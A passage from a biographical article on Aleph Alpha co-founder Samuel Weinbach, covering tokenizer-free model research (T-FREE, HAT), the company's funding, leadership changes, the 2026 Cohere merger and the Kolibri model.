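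The language-transfer experiment is better evidence on quality. The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on English, one with T-FREE and one with the English-built Unigram tokenizer in the first row of the table. It then trained both for 20,000 more steps on German, with 20% English mixed in. The T-FREE model was already better at German before the switch. It then improved by about 5% on average and came close to its English level, while the other model barely improved. Both got slightly worse at English, but the T-FREE model declined less.

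The result is based on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and a weak baseline. Few developers who wanted a German model would keep a tokenizer built only on English. The paper does not compare T-FREE with a multilingual tokenizer like Teuken's, a comparison that would show how much T-FREE adds over a tokenizer that already covers German.

Deiseroth and colleagues named several other limits. They tested nothing larger than 3 billion parameters, and they did not study Chinese or programming tasks in detail. Very long words might cause numerical problems because their embeddings are sums of many rows. The team considered this negligible because words of more than ten letters are rare in the English data, but that reasoning is weaker for German. A trigram that occurs twice in a word, like "ana" in "banana", counts only once.

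### From trigrams to bytes

Aleph Alpha's next design, known as HAT, kept whole words as the unit and dropped both the trigrams and the dictionary. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* in January 2025. Weinbach is not among the four authors, but Aleph Alpha's *T-Free* treats HAT as part of the research direction that began with the 2024 paper.

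HAT consists of three transformers. A small encoder reads the text byte by byte (a byte is one letter in plain English text) and combines the bytes of each word into one embedding. The large backbone in the middle works only on these word embeddings and predicts a representation of the next word. A small decoder then spells out that word byte by byte, so the model isn't limited to a fixed list of words. In tests with up to 7 billion parameters, HAT matched ordinary models that used the same amount of computing, and it handled misspellings and further training in new languages better.

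Because the backbone is an ordinary transformer, the company could also take one from an existing model. In April 2025 it released a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the tokenizer removed, and later a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, according to Aleph Alpha's *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B*. The conversion replaced about 1.05 billion parameters in the input and output layers with 213 million in the encoder and decoder. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), the technical report of March 2026, compares both with the original. Scores are percentages:

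| Test, before instruction training | HAT, from scratch | Converted Llama | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge, English | 66.5 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| TriviaQA, English | 64.7 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, English | 63.5 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| MMMLU, general knowledge, German | 61.8 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, German | 59.1 | 53.7 | 47.4 |
| HellaSwag, German | 68.7 | 65.7 | 61.6 |
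| Bytes per backbone position, German MMMLU | 6.03 | 6.03 | 3.33 |

The clearest gain is in the last row, where the backbone processes little more than half as many positions for the same German text. The lead in the German scores is harder to attribute, because Aleph Alpha also trained on German text it had selected and partly generated itself. Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2026), in *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, found that such data alone significantly improved an 8-billion-parameter HAT model. After instruction training, the HAT models kept their lead on several German tests, but Llama's own instruction-trained version was ahead on English MMLU and far ahead on TriviaQA.

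Shorter sequences have not yet made the models faster when serving users. According to the technical report, HAT handled fewer requests at a time than an ordinary model that needs the same amount of computation, although Aleph Alpha claims in a blog post that the efficiency "directly translates into lower costs". Servers process many users' texts together, and with HAT those texts reach the end of a word at different moments, so some must wait or the backbone runs below capacity.

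Reviewers of the HAT paper pointed out that cutting text into words by fixed rules is a kind of tokenization, so the label "tokenizer-free" is open to dispute. The company answers that a tokenizer needs a finite vocabulary with a table row for each entry, whereas HAT accepts any string of bytes. A table of every three-byte string alone would need more than 16 million rows. The distinction is sound, but HAT still depends on sensible rules for where words end.

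### Rival designs

Among competing designs, H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the bytes while it learns to predict them. AU-Net, from *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), keeps fixed word boundaries but also combines words into larger groups. The paper cites both T-FREE and the tokenizer study. *Bolmo* (2025) is closest to the Llama conversion because it also turns trained models that use tokenizers into byte-level ones.

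By late 2026 researchers had not settled on one approach. *Byte Language Models* (2026) explores transformers that keep every byte separate throughout the network, which makes sequences much longer. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) keeps the tokenizer but represents each token by a combination of hashes instead of its own table row. Deiseroth and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2024, noting that their compression would also work on ordinary tokens. The MultiHashFormer paper criticises T-FREE as language-dependent because it relies on similar spelling. The criticism is fair for the shared slots, which help most among related words in the same script, but T-FREE's short sequences in Russian and Arabic come from cutting at spaces and don't depend on spelling.

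### Papers after May 2025

The bibliography *Samuel Weinbach* was last updated on 17 May 2025, and he has published since. The March 2026 report on the HAT models lists him under Aleph Alpha Research and credits him and Yasser Jadidi with research and project coordination. It marks both as core contributors, meaning they spent more than half of the project time on this work. It does not list him under architecture, training data or evaluation.

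A second later item, a 2025 conference paper by nearly the same team, including Weinbach, is probably the published version of an older paper. It is listed in the dblp bibliography of Alexander Arno Weber, a Teuken co-author, but was still missing from Weinbach's own list in May.

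## Leadership roles and the merger with Cohere, 2023 to 2026

In March 2026, when the HAT report credited Weinbach and Yasser Jadidi with coordinating the research, they shared the title of Co-Chief Research Officer at Aleph Alpha. Announcements from the company's first years call Weinbach a co-founder, and there seems to be no public record of a separate job title before 2024. Aleph Alpha first described his job in *Lighthouse for sovereign AI development in Germany* (2024), a press release about a new research organisation that he and Jadidi were to lead.

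The latest dated source for Weinbach's title is a 16 September 2026 article on the Canadian news site BetaKit, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants*. Riehl (2026) reported that he was still co-chief research officer and would become chief research officer of Cohere, the Toronto company that is combining with Aleph Alpha.

| Date of source | Weinbach's role | Source |
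|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Co-founder | Press release on the Series A round |
| 25 July 2024 | Co-founder, leading Aleph Alpha Research with Jadidi | Aleph Alpha |
| January 2026 (copy of an undated page) | Co-Founder and Co-Chief Research Officer | Aleph Alpha, *About Us* |
| 16 September 2026 | Co-founder and co-chief research officer, due to become Cohere's chief research officer | Riehl |

### The 2023 funding round

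The research organisation got its money from a disputed Series B round of more than $500 million, which Aleph Alpha announced in November 2023. The Schwarz Group, the retail company that owns Lidl, led the round together with Bosch and the Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (IPAI), an AI campus in Heilbronn. In July 2024 the German business press reported that only about €110 million of the funding was equity, while €300 million was research funding and €60 million was commitments to place orders.

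The three amounts add up to €470 million, or about $500 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the headline figure was roughly the total the backers had promised. It was more than four times what investors had paid for a stake in Aleph Alpha. A company can spend equity investment as it likes, but it must spend research funding on research and deliver something in return for an order.

The €300 million went to Aleph Alpha Research, the organisation Weinbach leads. About two weeks after the press reports, Aleph Alpha explained that the non-profit IPAI Foundation owns the research company and that Aleph Alpha has an exclusive licence to commercialise all of its results. The researchers were to make their models, algorithms and training code freely available for research and education. From 2024, Weinbach therefore headed a company that Aleph Alpha, which he co-founded, did not own. Aleph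 Alpha called the funding "long-term" but did not say how many years it had to last, so the annual budget is unknown.

### Aleph Alpha Research

The new organisation's main task was to find ways to adapt large language models to a customer's needs using little data and computing power, and to extend them to new languages and subjects. It was also to continue the company's work on tracing and auditing what a model does. Weinbach had already published on most of these topics.

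Aleph Alpha's research page highlights seven methods, and Weinbach co-wrote the original papers on five of them: MAGMA, AtMan, MultiFusion, u-μP and the trigram version of T-FREE. He did not co-write the original papers on the other two, HAT and Divergent Token Metrics, but he did co-write the later technical report on HAT. Divergent Token Metrics are a way of testing compressed models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for instance by storing each parameter with fewer digits. The usual tests average the damage over many tokens, which can hide a serious error. For example, if the original model writes that a contract ends in March and the compressed one writes May, the answer is wrong, but the average hardly changes because only one token is different. Divergent Token Metrics are instead based on the points where the compressed model chooses a different token from the original.

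Aleph Alpha says on the page that AtMan can show a user "how evidence has caused AI outputs". Weinbach and his co-authors made a weaker claim in the paper, that the method shows which input makes the output diverge.

Much of the work involves outside partners. Lab 1141, a joint group with TU Darmstadt, works on making AI explainable and continues the collaboration behind AtMan. With ETH Zurich, Aleph Alpha hosts doctoral and postdoctoral positions on agentic systems, in which a model carries out tasks in several steps. Graphcore engineers helped adapt the company's models to Graphcore's chips.

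It is unclear how Weinbach and Jadidi divide the leadership. Jadidi had been head of AI research at Bosch and then worked at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In 2024 he was given the title of Chief Research Officer, but Aleph Alpha wrote that he would support Weinbach, which suggests that Weinbach was senior. By January 2026 their titles were equal. The company also credited Weinbach with a "pivotal role" in many of its innovations and gave explainability as its only example. His publication record supports this example, as he was one of three equal main contributors to AtMan.

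### From language models to PhariaAI

In August 2024, a month after presenting the research organisation, Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, software that companies and public authorities can use to build, run and audit their own AI applications. The company described it as an "operating system for generative AI". The language model is only one component of PhariaAI, whereas Luminous had been a family of language models that competed with those of OpenAI and others.

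Weinbach's organisation still trained models, and at the launch it released two with 7 billion parameters each, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control and its control-aligned variant, along with the complete training code. The licence allowed non-commercial research and education, as promised in July. Both models were about half the size of the Luminous model that Weinbach's team had used for M-VADER in 2022.

In a joint statement in July, he and Jadidi had already set out priorities that suited this change. "Our aim is not to achieve impressive results on generic benchmarks", they said. They wanted to develop applications for particular fields, and thought that adapting to concrete industrial needs was essential for demonstrating productivity gains.

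This was a reasonable aim for a small developer that could not outspend OpenAI, and a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model will be useful in a factory or a ministry. But the aim also makes the research harder to judge, because few outsiders can inspect a customer's internal application, while anyone can rerun a public benchmark. The organisation still used benchmarks, and the 2026 report on the HAT models, which Weinbach helped to coordinate, relies on them throughout.

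### New management in 2025

In July 2025 Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's e-commerce business, became Co-CEO alongside Andrulis, and Ilhan Scheer joined from the consulting firm Accenture as Chief Growth Officer. Aleph Alpha (2025) said the changes were meant to help it sell PhariaAI more effectively. By then, the product division under Christopher Kränzler was the largest in a company of more than 300 people.

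That autumn Andrulis stepped down as Co-CEO to become chairman of the board. Spörri and Scheer took over what Aleph Alpha called "full operational responsibility", and Scheer was to become the second Co-CEO on 1 January 2026. Neither announcement mentions Weinbach, and there is no sign that his duties changed.

The *About Us* page lists an executive team of eight, including Weinbach and Jadidi but not Andrulis, so Weinbach was the only founder left in the company's day-to-day management. The page still gives Scheer's old post of Chief Growth Officer, so the list probably dates from the last months of 2025. Weinbach was Co-Chief Research Officer by then, but exactly when he received the title is unknown.

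A review by the new management led to about 50 job cuts, which the company announced by March 2026. If the workforce was still about 300, that was roughly one job in six. Aleph Alpha did not say which departments lost staff, so the effect on research is unclear.

### The merger with Cohere

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced on 24 April 2026 that they would merge. Cohere also builds language models for companies and governments, but it is much larger. Many of Aleph Alpha's customers are public bodies in the European Union, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company cited these relationships as a major reason for the deal. The partners planned a customised AI service for highly regulated organisations. Stackit, the Schwarz Group's cloud business, would host and sell the service.

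The two companies publicly call the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told BetaKit in April that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. The *Financial Times* reported a value of around $20 billion for the combined company. The Schwarz Group, already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised to invest €500 million in the combined company's next funding round.

The definitive agreement followed on 16 September. The combined company will keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain as a research centre. Cohere announced two senior appointments, those of Weinbach and Scheer, that would take effect when the deal closed. Scheer would become chief operating officer.

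This is a considerable promotion for Weinbach, from sharing the top research post at a company of a few hundred people to holding it at one several times as large. It would also give him influence over models he has criticised in his research. The T-FREE paper cites Cohere's Command-R as an example of a model that devotes billions of parameters to its vocabulary. It is unclear whether Cohere will adopt a design without a tokenizer.

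The ownership of Aleph Alpha Research could complicate the plan for Heidelberg. Under the 2024 arrangement, a buyer of Aleph Alpha would acquire the exclusive licence to the research results but not the research company, which belonged to the IPAI Foundation. The foundation may have agreed to different terms since then.

In September the deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected it to close before the end of the year. It has probably closed. On 13 November, in a post about two other acquisitions, Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among four deals it had "completed" in 2026. But Cohere may have used the word loosely, since the post links to the September announcement of the signing rather than to a notice of closing. If the deal has closed, Weinbach should now be Cohere's chief research officer, but as of early December 2026 there is no known public confirmation that he has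 taken up the role.

### Kolibri

On 3 October, seventeen days after the signing, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a language model for German and English. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Kumar (2026) reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* that the model has 78 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion of them for each token.

This is possible because Kolibri is a mixture of experts rather than a dense model like GPT-NeoX-20B. It contains many smaller networks, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kolibri therefore uses about 4.5% of its parameters per token and needs about as much computing for each one as a 3.5-billion-parameter model.

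The saving does not extend to memory, because the next token may need different experts and all 78 billion parameters have to be available. At the usual two bytes each, they need 156 gigabytes, about twice the capacity of one 80-gigabyte GPU. Such a design is most useful on several GPUs serving many users, and LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) likewise found the model efficient on distributed infrastructure. The French trade publication did not consider it the strongest open-weight reasoning model, but saw its specialisation in German and its compliance with European law as further advantages.

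Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri from scratch in Germany and Finland and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The licence for the 2024 Pharia models did not. For a customer worried about foreign control, the licence may matter more than the country of training, because a ministry that has downloaded Kolibri can keep running it on its own servers no matter who owns Aleph Alpha, even if the owner has a headquarters in Canada.

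Weinbach was one of the two heads of research when Kolibri appeared. His personal part in building it is unclear.

### Public statements

Weinbach has said very little in public under his own name. Apart from the joint statement with Jadidi, the clearest example comes from the ALL IN conference in Montréal, where Cohere announced the September agreement. When asked on stage whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, he said yes and added, "That's why we're joining forces."

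An executive could hardly have said anything else at the announcement of his own company's merger. The answer also depends on what rivalry means. LeMagIT's assessment of Kolibri gives little reason to expect Aleph Alpha's models to match the most capable American ones soon. The two companies could more realistically compete for governments and regulated industries that want to keep their data at home, and Riehl reported that both present the merger as a bid for this market. Even there they compete with the French company Mistral, which had announced a €3 billion funding round the week before.

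Weinbach does not seem to have set out his own views on explainability, European independence or the risks of AI in any interview, podcast or talk. Several of his papers take positions on such questions. The 2020 paper argues that people need explanations before they can trust a machine's strategy, and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper argues that releasing large models helps safety research. He had four co-authors on the first and sixteen on the second, so neither can be read as a statement of his own views.
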